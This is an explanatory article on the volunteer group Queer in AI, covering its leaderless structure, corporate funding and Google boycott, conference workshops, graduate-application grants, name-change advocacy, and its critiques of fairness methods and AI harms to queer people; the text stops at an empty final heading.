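# Queer in AI: how it is run and its work on AI harms

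## What Queer in AI is and how it runs without a single head

Queer in AI is a volunteer-run organisation of LGBTQIA+ people who study or work in artificial intelligence (AI). It runs workshops and social events at research conferences, helps queer students pay for graduate school applications, and presses conferences and publishers to treat queer researchers better. It has no president or director. In early 2023 it had about 870 members in more than 47 countries and organised most of its work through a shared workspace on Slack, a messaging service.

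On its website, Queer in AI defines "queer" as an umbrella term for people with non-normative sexual orientations, romantic orientations or genders, including people who are still questioning their identity. Like Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning, it is an affinity group, meaning an organisation for researchers who share an identity. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, sets aside events for such groups. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2026 Affinity Events*, Cintas, Sahni and colleagues (2026) describe workshops with a looser range of topics than ordinary ones, meant to build research communities inside each group and draw attention to the problems its members face.

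Queer in AI grew out of an informal meetup at NeurIPS in 2017. Its published accounts date the founding to 2018, the year of its first full workshop, also at NeurIPS. Natalia Bilenko and Raphael Gontijo-Lopes were among the founders. The group is still active. NeurIPS (2025) announced a Queer in AI workshop and socials in San Diego, plus a joint event in Mexico City with Latinx in ML and Women in ML. The NeurIPS *affinity events* schedule listed the workshop as a full-day event on 4 December 2025. In 2026, three of the co-organisers of *Common Ground*, a workshop at the computing fairness conference FAccT, listed Queer in AI as an affiliation.

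The detailed record is older, and most of it comes from one paper. Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023), in *Queer In AI*, presented the organisation as a case study at FAccT, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. The byline lists 49 names plus the collective "Organizers of QueerInAI", so the group is describing itself. This has advantages, since the paper reports the group's accounts to the cent and spends a whole section on what goes wrong. But nobody outside the group ran the surveys or checked the motives it gives for its decisions. Other researchers have still drawn on the paper, which had 53 citations in Scopus by April 2026.

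Many people in AI ethics favour participatory design, which is designing a system or programme with the people it affects. Companies often consult a community for appearance's sake and give it no power over the result, which critics call participation washing. Ovalle and colleagues offer Queer in AI as an alternative, where the affected community starts and runs the programmes itself. They name three principles: decentralised organising, community-led initiatives, and intersectionality, the view that forms of disadvantage such as racism and transphobia combine and must be studied together. Decentralised organising is the easiest to test, since it depends on who makes decisions and who handles the money.

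### Why the president went

For its first two years Queer in AI had a president and officers, like most societies, but it then moved to a structure without a single head. Ovalle and colleagues explain the change partly by arguing that queer people differ too much for any one person or small committee to represent them all. A president would also be an obvious target for the organised harassment that well-known queer activists often face. The volunteers were also short of time, outside support and recognition, which made it unwise for the organisation to depend on a few of them.

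Queer in AI did not have to be leaderless. Black in AI, another affinity group that began in 2017, now lists a chief executive, a board chair, several directors and a chief of staff. Spreading the work over more people leaves an attacker without a single target, but it also makes more people visible, which weakens the harassment argument for having no leader. A version of Queer in AI's website from about 2022 names 17 core organisers, usually with their university or employer and in several cases with a Twitter handle.

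### From a Slack thread to a programme

A programme usually starts when somebody describes a bad experience in a public Slack channel, others recognise it, and a few of them decide to act. One discussion about conference registration forms whose gender questions left people out led to a written guide for conference organisers. The campaign against deadnaming (calling a person, often a transgender person, by a former name without consent) in citations began the same way.

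The volunteers coordinate mostly in the channel that other members use for memes, introductions and talk about pets. Ovalle and colleagues think this mixing matters because any member can read the planning and join in, and someone who stops taking part for a few months can return without losing touch. In early 2023, only four of the 49 active channels were private, and organisers reserved those for discussions involving personally identifiable information.

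Events work in much the same way. Members who already plan to attend a conference organise the workshop or social there. They need no experience, and more seasoned organisers often encourage a junior member to lead while they mentor them. Volunteers eventually need money, equipment or speaker fees, and then they turn to people with more standing. Core organisers are volunteers with a sustained record of organising. A diversity, equity and inclusion admin (DEIA) is a core organiser on a paid one-year contract who does more of the administration. Financial stewards help to find the funds.

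Ovalle and colleagues cite message statistics as evidence of openness. Members had sent more than 133,000 messages, including private one-to-one messages, and a little over 25,000, about a fifth, had gone to public channels. Ovalle and colleagues emphasise instead that public channels drew 57% of all views. But a post in a busy channel has hundreds of possible readers and a one-to-one message has one, so public channels would draw a large share of views almost regardless of where the real decisions were made. The low share of public messages is also weak evidence that decisions were made privately, since much of the private traffic is presumably friends chatting.

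Joining is also somewhat harder than Ovalle and colleagues suggest when they write that taking part has no more of a barrier than joining a Slack channel. Queer in Robotics, a newer group that uses the same workspace, tells people to email a request with a proper bio and warns that organisers might decline it. A community that worries about harassment has good reason to screen newcomers, but it means that "public" channels are visible only to people who have already been let in.

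### Who has power in practice

Ovalle and colleagues acknowledge that some hierarchy remains. They write that Queer in AI's core organisers share "considerable power in steering the direction of its initiatives". The core organisers and the DEIAs also settle the rare questions that members cannot discuss openly, such as those involving personal data. The website listed 17 core organisers and two DEIAs in about 2022, roughly 2% of the membership.

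Queer in AI also has some formal procedures. Under its *code of conduct*, a person who faces harassment can write to a Safety Team or to any organiser. Team members do not handle complaints about themselves, and anyone who would rather deal with an outsider can go to oSTEM, the non-profit that acts as Queer in AI's parent organisation.

Because power in Queer in AI is informal, newer members may not see who decides what or know whom to ask, and people unused to loose social networks have trouble getting involved. Volunteers coordinate among themselves on whatever they choose, which makes it hard to keep track of what is going on, particularly for neurodivergent members. Past organisers have reported exhaustion and anxiety after falling behind on their own schedules.

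In the 2021–2022 organiser survey, 70% of organisers reported a lack of time, by far the most common difficulty. Only 25% had received any recognition for the work from a boss or academic adviser, and none had received an award. Still, 85% felt they had helped communities they care about, and 75% said they had been part of a community that brought them joy. The sample was small. The career stages in the survey add up to between 35 and 44 respondents, close to the number of authors on the paper, so many respondents were probably also authors.

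Queer in AI has tried to limit hierarchy in two ways. DEIAs serve a fixed one-year term, so that no one gains permanent influence by holding a paid post. Volunteers who have been active throughout the preceding year become core organisers, so the inner group keeps taking in new people. In 2023 Queer in AI also planned structured training in finance, sponsorship and workshop organising, because much of the hierarchy comes from only a few people knowing how things work.

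But the promotion rule rewards a year of steady unpaid work, which most organisers lack the time to do. Ovalle and colleagues acknowledge that volunteering requires a computer, an internet connection and enough income to work for free. All activities require English, and meetings often suit European and American time zones at the expense of much of Asia. People who can't meet these conditions mostly can't gain influence. The survey results fit this. Women and lesbians were underrepresented among the organisers, who also lacked diversity in place of origin, ethnicity, caste and disability, among other things. Queer in AI gave up its president because no small group could represent everyone, but it now relies on a small group that, by its own account, doesn't represent everyone. Ovalle and colleagues call the tension between decentralisation and hierarchy an open problem.

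### Where the money comes from

Funding is where the authors think Queer in AI struggles most to live up to its principles. The organisation spent $100,658 in 2022. Of this, $40,435 went to aid for graduate school applicants, $14,500 to speakers' fees, $6,941 to travel grants, accommodation and conference registration, and $5,000 to emergency grants. Although volunteers run the organisation, about a third of its spending, $33,220, went to two DEIA contractors for administrative work.

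Ovalle and colleagues report income of $78,000 from corporate sponsors, $13,711 from donations and $5,000 from grants. By those figures, companies supplied 81% of the year's income. The appendix lists another $10,000 from oSTEM, which lowers the corporate share to 73%. It also has the figures needed to calculate the share for earlier years. The table below excludes money carried over from the year before.

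| Year | Companies | Donations and grants | oSTEM | Companies' share | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $17,500 | – | – | 100% | $15,079 |
| 2019 | $82,500 | – | – | 100% | $28,036 |
| 2020 | $107,500 | – | $10,000 | 91% | $33,532 |
| 2021 | $97,500 | $33,288 | $20,000 | 65% | $107,372 |
| 2022 | $78,000 | $18,711 | $10,000 | 73% | $100,658 |

Queer in AI was at first funded entirely by companies. It has since come to rely on them somewhat less, mainly because of donations, though these fell by more than half between 2021 and 2022. In its accounts, the spending lines add up to more than the printed totals, by about $7,800 for 2020 and $7,700 for 2022. The group therefore ended 2022 with a surplus of about $6,000 if the printed total is right, or a deficit of about $1,600 if the sum of the lines is. Neither result would have threatened it, because it started that year with $174,021,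 enough to cover more than a year and a half of spending at the 2022 rate.

In return for their money, sponsors get access to CVs from members who opt in, short speaking slots, and recruiting booths at events. Ovalle and colleagues concede that relying on sponsors may call the group's independence into question. They also accuse the big technology companies that fund it of complicity in oppression and genocide, citing the policing of Palestinians as an example. They say the group takes the money because it has few alternatives. Many members are students or early in their careers and have little to give, and many public science funders, including the US National Science Foundation, leave queer people out of many of their diversity programmes.

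Queer in AI receives and pays out funds through oSTEM, which describes it to potential sponsors as "an oSTEM team" (oSTEM, 2021). For security reasons, oSTEM lets only one Queer in AI organiser send payments by PayPal. Every wire transfer and credit card payment has to come from oSTEM's chief executive, so Queer in AI depends on one person outside the organisation for those payments.

The arrangement is hardest on members outside the West. PayPal works poorly in China, India, many African countries and parts of South America, so a speaker or scholarship holder there depends on a wire transfer, which is slower and takes more paperwork. US law also taxes honoraria and some other payments above a certain threshold, which means either a lengthy registration or extra fees. Payments also set off false fraud alerts that organisers have to spend time clearing. Access to a bank account is much harder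 to share across a decentralised group than the planning of a workshop.

### The break with Google

The best-known decision about money came on 10 May 2021, when Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021) jointly ended their sponsorship relationship with Google. (Widening NLP is a similar group in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language.) They condemned what they described as the dismissal of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had managed Google's Ethical AI team, and of April Christina Curley, whose departure they saw as a setback for the recruitment of Black engineers. The break was to last until Google addressed the harm. They also invited Google's leadership to meet "the leadership teams of our organizations", a phrase that fits Queer in AI poorly because it had given up its officers. Ovalle and colleagues call the break a mutual decision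 with Black in AI but do not describe how Queer in AI's members reached it.

The decision cost Queer in AI $20,000 a year, about a sixth of its new income in 2020. The group could afford this sacrifice because it had carried $130,852 into 2021. According to The Next Web (2021), none of the three groups had ever turned down a corporate sponsor before. Ovalle and colleagues wrote in 2023 that Queer in AI had dropped or refused many sponsors on ethical grounds, but they name only Google. If both accounts are right, the other refusals all happened within about two years.

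The break also did not extend to Google's parent company, Alphabet, which owns the AI laboratory DeepMind as well. Google and DeepMind had sponsored Queer in AI separately, and Stark (2020), in *Thanks & Sponsor Booths*, directed visitors at that year's NeurIPS workshop to a booth for each. DeepMind gave $20,000 in both 2021 and 2022. The 2021 payment might have arrived before the May announcement, but the 2022 payment must have come after it. Google and DeepMind had together given $40,000 a year in 2019 and 2020, so the boycott halved the money from Alphabet's companies. In 2022, DeepMind still supplied about a quarter of Queer in AI's corporate funding.

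Ovalle and colleagues do not say why DeepMind stayed. The 2021 statement was about Google Research, and DeepMind was a separate organisation at the time, which may be the only reason. The boycott didn't extend to individuals either. Queer in AI's website of about 2022 listed Gontijo-Lopes, one of the founders, as a researcher at Google Brain. It listed one of the two DEIAs as a founding member of the Alphabet Workers Union who had led campaigns for worker protections at Google.

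## Workshops, financial aid and changes to conferences and publishing

Much of Queer in AI's work responds to its members' complaints about a lack of community and role models. In its 2021–22 community survey of 252 people, 77% named a lack of community as an obstacle to entering AI, and 74% named a lack of role models. The survey also covered safety, and Ovalle and colleagues report that 67% of members had experienced at least one incident in 2021, most often jokes and innuendos (48%) or deliberate exclusion (44%). About 11% said that someone had pursued, followed or stalked them, and 24% had feared for their physical safety, including 37% of respondents in countries that are unsafe for queer people.

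Queer in AI sent the survey to its Slack members and to people who came to its events, and put it at the top of its website. Everyone who answered had already come across the group and chose to respond, so these numbers do not describe queer researchers in general. The bias could run in either direction, since people with bad experiences have more reason to look for such a group, while people afraid of exposure may stay away from it.

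Every question was also optional. The percentages for the twelve types of incident all correspond to whole numbers of people out of 140, which suggests that about 110 of the 252 respondents skipped that question. If they skipped it because nothing had happened to them, the share of respondents who had at least one incident would be about 37% rather than 67%.

### How a workshop comes together

Members organise each workshop, often with a junior member leading. They ask on Slack for topics and speakers, and need a slot from the conference. For its 2026 events, NeurIPS (2026) asked each affinity group to submit an application form and a signed conduct agreement by 28 June. The workshop organisers also find and pay the speakers, and arrange live captions where a conference has poor accessibility for disabled people.

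Queer in AI sets few requirements for presenting at its workshops. MaryLena Bleile, a member of the group, described the plans for a 2021 workshop at ICML, another large machine learning conference, to Nash of the *Dallas Voice*. People could submit work in any format, and the organisers would reject nothing without reviewing it. Presenters would get free conference registration, and anyone who wanted company could ask for a buddy. Submissions had to be about queer people and AI or come from a queer researcher, whose work did not have to relate to queerness.

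The full-day workshop at NeurIPS 2024 opened with an introduction and a talk on designing technology for gender transition, followed by a panel on queer storytelling and another on participatory AI and data governance. Attendees then had two working sessions on the second panel's topic, separated by half an hour for sponsors' booths. One of the ten posters was about how the language model Grok-2 depicts queer mental health. Another was about secure aggregation, a technique for combining data from many devices without revealing what each one contributed.

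Members also use the workshops to discuss subjects rarely covered at large AI conferences, such as queerness, caste and AI in 2021. Some of the research presented is at an early stage. The programme published by NAACL (2022), a conference on natural language processing, included a paper on developing WinoQueer, a test for anti-queer bias in language models. A year earlier, Queer in AI launched monthly online sessions for undergraduates at the same conference, which NAACL's *Queer in AI Undergraduate Mentorship Program* (2021) advertised as help with getting academic and industry jobs.

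Being seen at a queer event can out a person, so the organisers take steps to protect privacy. At the 2019 NeurIPS workshop they introduced badge stickers, blue for people who were happy to be photographed and red for those who were not. Most people seemed to pick blue, according to VentureBeat (2019), but only 42% of respondents to that year's community survey said they were out. For its online ICML workshop in 2021, Queer in AI banned screenshots and screen recording and required participants to keep each other's identities confidential (Queer in AI, *ICML 2021*, 2021).

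Most events need no sign-up, and where one does, the organisers delete the names straight afterwards, so nobody knows exactly how many people have attended. Ovalle and colleagues put the total in the hundreds. VentureBeat reported about 350 by the end of 2019, counting from a first meetup that it dates to 2016, a year earlier than the group does.

### What the events have achieved

Between 2017 and 2022, Queer in AI held 13 workshops and 35 social events. It ran a workshop at NeurIPS every year from 2018 and at ICML every year from 2019, and by 2022 it had added NAACL, FAccT and ICLR (another machine learning conference). The number of socials rose from five in 2019 to eleven in 2020. Nine of those eleven were online and needed no venue or travel.

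In 2022, members gave an average rating of 3.38 out of 5 for how welcome they felt at AI conferences. Queer attendees gave Queer in AI's own workshops an average of 4.16, and about 47% of them gave the top mark. This is weak evidence that the workshops have changed anything, because people who choose to go to a queer event will usually feel more welcome there than at the wider conference, and the two averages may come from different groups of people. To show an effect, Queer in AI would need ratings from the same people before and after a workshop, or a comparison between conferences with and without one.

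Queer researchers may have felt no more welcome at AI conferences in 2022 than in 2019. VentureBeat reported an average rating of 3 for conferences in 2019, on a scale from 0 to 5. If the 2022 scale ran from 1 to 5, as five-point scales usually do, both averages are about 60% of the way up their scales.

Many members can't get to the conferences. Of those who said a lack of funding had kept them away, 88% were Black, indigenous, people of colour, transgender, neurodivergent or disabled. This is weak evidence of inequality, because the list is so broad that it would cover a large part of the membership anyway, and Ovalle and colleagues give no matching figure for the members who could afford to go. Queer in AI pays for some people's travel and registration, and sometimes it holds an unofficial social near the venue instead. It did so for the 2023 conference of AAAI, an AI society, where it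 considered the fees exorbitant and the effort to waive them negligible.

The events have continued since then. Queer in AI (2025) ran a workshop alongside NAACL in May 2025, and Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2025) edited its papers as the *Proceedings of the Queer in AI Workshop*. The NeurIPS workshop in December 2025 included LaRochelle's *Queering the Map Demo* (2025), about an online map where people post queer memories, and NeurIPS's *Being a Queer AI Researcher Fishbowl Panel* (2025). In a fishbowl panel, audience members can usually take a seat among the speakers.

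Queer in AI was also accepted at EurIPS, a newer European conference in Copenhagen. The conference's *Affinity workshops* (2025) lists it with two other accepted groups, Women in Machine Learning and the Learning Theory Alliance. In June 2026 members helped develop the *Common Ground* session at FAccT in Montréal, where small groups were to discuss how queer people respond to harmful algorithms.

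ICML's list of affinity events for 2026 includes workshops for women, Latin American researchers, Muslims and researchers from developing economies, but none for Queer in AI. The group may still have held a social there, which the list would not necessarily include.

### Paying for graduate school applications

One round of graduate school applications can cost more than $1,000. Universities in North America and parts of Europe charge roughly $50 to $150 per programme. Applicants also pay for transcripts, admissions tests such as the GRE, and often translations and an English exam. The GRE costs three times the average monthly salary in Ethiopia. Ovalle and colleagues argue that queer applicants are especially likely to struggle with these costs, because some have lost their family's financial support and some pay for gender-affirming healthcare themselves. Queer in AI and its parent non-profit,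 oSTEM, cover application costs through a joint aid programme.

| Academic year | Maximum grant | Recipients | Total paid | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | $750 | 31 | $16,689 | $538 |
| 2021–22 | $1,250 | 81 | $70,607 | $872 |
| 2022–23 (to early 2023) | $1,250 | 48 | $40,476 | $843 |

The programme's size seems to have depended more on money than on demand. In Queer in AI's *Graduate School Application Programs* (2021), the organisers told applicants that they had closed that year's round because the budget had run out. They also offered to match students with mentors in a similar field who could help with their applications. The fall in recipients the next year followed a budget cut from $73,768 to $41,711. By early 2023 only $1,235 of this was left, enough for one or two more grants, so the final count for that year can't have been much above 48 unless the group found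 more money.

For 2023–24 the maximum went back down to $750. Applicants used oSTEM and Queer in AI's *2023 oSTEM/Queer in AI Grad App Scholarship Application* (2023) to list their expenses, explain why they needed the aid, describe their gender and orientation in a few words, and link to a website or social media profile. Those without either could send a student card or an unofficial transcript. Nobody had to prove a low income, and the organisers took applicants' word that they were queer.

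Ovalle and colleagues say the programme does not try to decide who is "deserving". This leaves some room for false claims, but people have little to gain from making them. oSTEM and Queer in AI preferred to reimburse people against receipts, although applicants who couldn't pay first could ask for the money in advance. Queer in AI's payment problems outside the West are probably a bigger obstacle for honest applicants.

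Of the 160 recipients, 46 answered an optional feedback survey. Two-thirds mentioned a lack of fee waivers from universities, 14% could not produce the documents required for a waiver, and 10% feared that applying for one would out them. The aid allowed 56% to take admissions tests, and 40% said it saved them from skipping groceries or bills. Most were able to apply to extra programmes, about six on average.

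Fewer than a third of recipients replied, and grateful recipients were probably more likely to reply. The claim about extra applications is still plausible, since six would cost $300 to $900 and the average grant was about $800. Ovalle and colleagues do not report how many recipients won a place, which would be a more important result for a programme meant to bring more queer people into research.

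The organisers themselves object that the programme's money ends up with rich universities and testing companies, whose fees are the reason poor applicants need help. They still argue for giving applicants the aid they need now, "even if doing so reinforces undesirable structures". This is convincing because the programme paid out only about $128,000 over three years. Withholding it on principle would hardly have affected the universities or the testing industry, but some applicants would have had to give up or wait a year. The group's survey data have also provided arguments for abolishing the GRE requirement and the fees.

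### Pressing conferences to change

Queer in AI decides how to run its workshops and award its grants, but its advocacy only works when others agree to act. For example, it can't change a conference's registration form itself.

When conferences moved online during the COVID-19 pandemic, Queer in AI found several problems with the software they used. Registration platforms required legal names, which could publicly deadname transgender attendees. Some platforms could not display pronouns. Chat software blocked words such as "queer" and "lesbian", presumably because its designers treated them as insults or sexual content. Its organisers raised these problems with individual conferences, then collected their advice in a public guide, which they revised with members and other affinity groups until they reached broad agreement.

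Most of the guide is practical advice for conferences. It says they should ask for a legal name only when they need one, offer gender categories that include everyone, and explain how they will use the answers. They should use data on gender and sexuality only for anonymous statistics, and have a quick way to report harassment. The guide also encourages conferences to invite queer keynote speakers and to pay all speakers according to effort, not seniority.

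Ovalle and colleagues admit that the guide "has seen relatively modest adoption". It still deals mostly with online events and covers too little about accessibility for disabled people. They credit Queer in AI with helping ICML, NeurIPS, NAACL and EMNLP (another language-processing conference) to revise their registration forms and diversity surveys. Some of these changes took a lot of work, and organisers sometimes had to threaten to withdraw Queer in AI's events. The threats may explain why the group achieved more through direct negotiations than through the guide, which conferences were free to ignore.

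Queer in AI had less leverage with the US National Science Foundation. It wrote to the agency to criticise its surveys of scientists for lacking questions on sexual orientation and gender identity, and offered to help design them. Ovalle and colleagues report no change as a result.

### The refusal over Abu Dhabi

The organisers of EMNLP 2022, held in Abu Dhabi, asked Queer in AI to endorse their safety measures, and the group refused. In a footnote on conference locations with unsafe legal and social climates for queer people, Ovalle and colleagues accuse EMNLP of including Queer in AI "predatorily", meaning for the conference's own benefit.

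They give two reasons for the refusal. The first is that the conference was operating in "a different domain of power for trans people", which seems to mean that trans visitors faced risks from the state that no conference could remove. The second is that an endorsement would have meant speaking for the entire queer community. The group had given up having a president for much the same reason.

EMNLP's *LGBTQ+ Visitor Considerations* (2022) was written mainly by a cisgender (not transgender) gay man who had lived in the United Arab Emirates with his partner for almost a decade and loved living there. He based the advice on his own experience and what he knew of other LGBTQ+ residents, and warned that it was not official legal advice. As a settled resident with an academic job, he was a useful source on everyday life in the country, but he couldn't say from experience how border officials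 would treat a trans visitor. An endorsement from Queer in AI would have made the measures look safer without reducing the risk. But its refusal to endorse them also left queer attendees without the group's judgement on which precautions were adequate. Queer in AI's list of events for 2022 includes no event at EMNLP, where it had held a social in each of the two previous years.

### Changing names in the scientific record

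When researchers change their names, citations of their older papers under the old name may out them, and many transgender researchers find these citations painful. Queer in AI wants publishers to correct names promptly, without asking for documents, and to remove the old name from every record. If a publisher can't edit something, such as a video, the group wants the author to be able to have a disclaimer added.

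Most AI conferences and publishers now have a name-change policy. Queer in AI shares the credit with the Name Change Policy Working Group, a separate body that also campaigned for the policies, and with the publishers that adopted them. Queer in AI also worked with the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main language-processing conferences, on a process for changing names and on measures to prevent deadnaming. Ovalle and colleagues say that the group "helped" with these changes, but the published record doesn't show how much would have happened without it.

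A policy does not solve the whole problem. Publishers can be slow to make corrections, and search engines may show the old name long after it has been corrected. Many authors also copy references from their own old files without checking them, though few mean any harm. In the community survey, cisgender respondents rated their awareness of deadnaming in citations at only 2.5 out of 5, even though they were interested enough in queer issues to answer a Queer in AI survey.

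The group therefore built a tool that finds these mistakes before publication:

1. An author gives it the PDF of a finished paper.
2. For each reference, it searches for a closely matching title in three databases: the ACL Anthology, which holds the association's own papers, DBLP, an index of computer science publications, and arXiv, a repository of preprints.
3. It compares the list of authors in the reference with the list in the database.
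4. If the two differ, it prompts the author to correct the reference.

This method lets the tool work without a list of people who have changed their names, which would be dangerous to keep. Because the tool also catches ordinary errors, such as a missing co-author, a warning doesn't reveal that anyone is transgender, and authors who don't care about deadnaming still have a reason to use it.

If a database still has the old name, the tool will find a match and give no warning. DBLP handles name changes better than many other platforms because it can use ORCID, a system of permanent identification numbers for researchers. The ACL has built the tool into the checks that authors run on the final version of a paper, so authors at its conferences use it even if they haven't heard of the problem. In early 2023, Queer in AI hoped to persuade other conferences to do the same.

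## What Queer in AI argues about AI harms

Queer in AI's organisers have signed two papers on how AI harms queer people. The 2023 case study by Ovalle and colleagues has an appendix on the limits of fairness methods. *Rebuilding Trust* (2021), by Ashwin, Agnew and colleagues, is about how to build and monitor AI systems that queer people could trust. Both papers rely heavily on other people's studies. Some of those studies are by Queer in AI members who published under their own names, so they are not statements by the group.

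### Four harms

Ovalle and colleagues say that language models mostly fail to account for non-binary people and their pronouns, which leads to misgendering (referring to someone as the wrong gender). One likely cause is a shortage of examples. In *Harms of Gender Exclusivity* (2021), Dev and colleagues, including Queer in AI organisers Anaelia Ovalle and Arjun Subramonian, counted over 15 million uses of "he" in the English Wikipedia but only about 4,500 of "xe", a pronoun some non-binary people use. Most of those uses of "xe" were the name of a company. The counts help explain why a model would misgender people, but they don't measure how often models do.

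Outing, or revealing someone's orientation or gender identity without consent, can put people in physical danger. Press reports in 2014 described Egyptian police using Grindr, a dating app, to trap gay people. Police can do this without AI, but *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* (Tomasev, McKee and colleagues, 2021) warns that AI could make such operations much larger. Facial recognition could match dating photos to names or identify people in recordings of protests and nightclubs, and chatbots could draw private information out of many users at once. The four authors worked at DeepMind but gave their personal views, and one of them, Jackie Kay, also co-wrote Queer in AI's 2023 paper.

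Moderation software can remove queer people's posts while trying to protect them from abuse. In 2019, Gomes, Antonialli and Oliva found that a system for detecting toxic speech routinely rated drag queens as offensive as white supremacists and associated words such as "gay" and "lesbian" with high toxicity. Drag queens are often rude in fun, and the system ignored context. Similar filters can remove queer text before anyone trains a model on it. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge and colleagues, 2021) found that mentions of sexual orientation were the most likely to be filtered out of a large web dataset. Its co-authors included William Agnew and Maarten Sap, who both signed the 2023 paper.

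The fourth harm comes from software built to infer sexuality from faces. In 2017, Stanford researchers trained a model on 35,326 facial images and reported high accuracy. Critics have since found serious flaws in the study. Ashwin and colleagues go further and argue that no person or machine can detect sexuality, because it is fluid and is about how someone experiences attraction. They compare the attempt to physiognomy, the discredited practice of judging character from faces, and say that no amount of queer participation could fix such a system.

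Tomasev and colleagues also reject the existing attempts, but they think later systems could plausibly become accurate, especially with records of what people do online. This is more convincing, because someone's searches and friendships can be good evidence of their orientation without defining it.

The case against these systems applies even to accurate ones, but inaccurate ones are dangerous too. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 people are gay and a system correctly classifies 80% of gay people and 80% of straight people. It would flag 40 gay people and 190 straight people as gay, so more than four-fifths of those flagged would be straight.

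Most of this evidence is from 2021 or earlier, and developers have replaced their models many times since. The drag queen study in particular is weak evidence of how a current system would rate the same posts. The objections to inferring sexuality and to collecting sensitive data depend less on any one model.

### Why a fairness check can miss discrimination

A group-fairness check compares a system's results for different groups. Suppose a company uses AI to shortlist 1,000 job applicants, 100 of whom are queer. The system shortlists 20% of the queer applicants and 30% of the others. A check by orientation would find the gap, but the company has recorded only legal gender, and the system treats men and women alike. In the invented figures below, the company then invites applicants to state their orientation, and 20 of the 100 queer applicants do so.

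| Basis of comparison | First group shortlisted | Second group shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| Actual orientation | 20 of 100 queer applicants (20%) | 270 of 900 others (30%) |
| Legal gender | 145 of 500 men (29%) | 145 of 500 women (29%) |
| Stated orientation | 6 of 20 who said they were queer (30%) | 284 of 980 others (29%) |

The system looks fair on both checks available to the company. The invitation didn't help because the people who answered happened to do better than the 80 who didn't, and the company counted those 80 with the straight applicants. This could easily happen in practice, for instance if people with strong applications feel safer coming out.

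Ovalle and colleagues argue that standard fairness methods assume identity is known, measurable, discrete and fixed. Privacy laws and the dangers of disclosure often keep identity unknown. They say that gender is almost never measurable, that discrete categories such as male and female leave people out, and that a genderfluid person's identity changes over time.

Missing information is the most serious of these problems. The objections about discrete and fixed identities are weaker against a simple check like the one above. A company can let applicants choose several labels and then compare the overlapping groups. It only needs to know how applicants identified when the system assessed them. Queer in AI's own survey lets people choose several labels, and the organisers still publish figures for each group.

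Ovalle and colleagues also object to correcting a system after its designers have ignored queer people. The usual correction requires more data about queer people, which creates new risks. If a system's purpose is harmful, as with software for detecting sexuality, making it equally accurate for every group doesn't help.

### When ignoring identity does harm

Some fairness methods try to make a system's decisions independent of identity. Ovalle and colleagues argue that this can hurt queer people on social networks, where software recommends new contacts. They cite a 2022 blog post by Subramonian on the same subject.

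Suppose a queer user joins a network with 1,000 other members, 50 of them queer. An ordinary recommendation system would learn from the user's friends and suggest similar people, many of whom might be queer. If its suggestions had to be independent of identity, only about one in 20 would be queer. If 100 members regularly posted anti-queer abuse and the system recommended them as often as other members, about two of every 20 people it suggested would be posting such abuse.

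The rule leads directly to the loss of queer contacts, which matters most to people who feel isolated offline. A network can avoid the contact with abusive members without knowing who is queer, by no longer recommending those members to anyone.

Ovalle and colleagues conclude that a system that benefits queer people will take their identities into account. But then the system has to collect or infer information about who is queer, and a list of suggestions based on it could out a user to anyone who sees the list. It would be safer to use only what people choose to reveal, for example by joining a queer group, and to let them turn such suggestions off.

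### Fairness without labels, and possible benefits

Tomasev and colleagues share much of this critique but put more hope in new technical methods. One is distributionally robust optimisation, which needs no record of who belongs to which group. Developers train a model to limit its worst average error on any group above a certain size. If a hiring model made most of its mistakes on queer applicants, this training would push it to make fewer mistakes on them.

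The method only reduces mistakes as defined by the training data. If past managers rejected good queer applicants and the developers treat those decisions as correct, copying them does not count as a mistake, so the method will not correct it. Tomasev and colleagues recognise the risk from biased hiring records and say that technical fixes are not enough without queer people's involvement.

They also describe benefits. One research team built a model to find patients who would benefit from drugs that prevent HIV infection. It identified 38.6% of future cases, but on the validation data it found 46.4% of cases among men and none among women. The researchers could see this failure because they knew the patients' sex. If the model had failed trans patients in the same way, they could not have seen it in records without gender identity.

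In work on content moderation, a model predicted homophobia in Portuguese tweets with 89.4% accuracy. That figure means little unless we know how common homophobia was in the sample. If one tweet in ten was homophobic, a system that never flagged anything would be 90% accurate.

Queer in AI doesn't reject all such uses. Ashwin and colleagues approve of work on detecting hate speech, and of a chatbot used to train counsellors at the Trevor Project, a suicide-prevention charity for LGBTQ+ young people. The two groups of authors disagree more about how much improved methods can help while companies keep control of the systems.

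### Who should control a system

Ashwin and colleagues probably wrote *Rebuilding Trust* for a consultation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was preparing guidance on managing AI risks. The paper's subtitle describes a "Queer in AI Approach to Artificial Intelligence Risk Management". NIST's notice, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021), extended the deadline for comments to 15 September 2021, and the paper appeared online on 4 October.

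Ashwin and colleagues argue that companies and governments have lost the trust of marginalised people and can't regain it by checking their own work. They say outsiders should test and monitor AI systems continually. They also say people affected by a system should be able to take part at every stage, from choosing the problem to monitoring the result. These people should consent to taking part, be paid for it, and have the power to change or stop the system.

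Paying people would not be enough without also giving them power. Ovalle and colleagues give the example of Kenyan workers who helped make OpenAI's ChatGPT less toxic but had no authority over it. The workers had to deal with descriptions of abuse and torture for less than $2 an hour, without adequate mental health support.

Someone also has to hold the power to stop systems, and queer people will not always agree. Ashwin and colleagues say trustworthy AI starts with funding and empowering grassroots groups like Queer in AI. They have an obvious interest in that recommendation. It is also somewhat at odds with the group's later refusal to speak for the entire queer community over the Abu Dhabi conference.

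On privacy, they discuss laws against discriminatory uses of personal data and four ways to hold companies accountable:

- Companies would publish what data they collect and which significant decisions they make with algorithms.
- They would assess the risks to individuals before using an automated system.
- They or outside auditors would examine the results afterwards.
- People could ask a human to review and explain a decision with serious effects, such as one about a job or insurance, as EU law already allows.

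Ashwin and colleagues want to combine these measures because the results of machine learning are hard to foresee. They also want to require more when a decision matters more, and to preserve people's existing right to sue for discrimination. The proposals are sensible, but they would protect everyone in much the same way.

The paper's proposals for queer users in particular are more radical. Queer and trans people would develop their own AI through user-owned cooperatives, so that many small organisations held the data instead of a few large companies. Users and developers could also flood commercial databases with false profiles, to make real queer people harder to find and the data less valuable. This would interfere with the audits that the paper also recommends, because auditors comparing queer users with others would have false profiles in their data.

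### Counting people without exposing them

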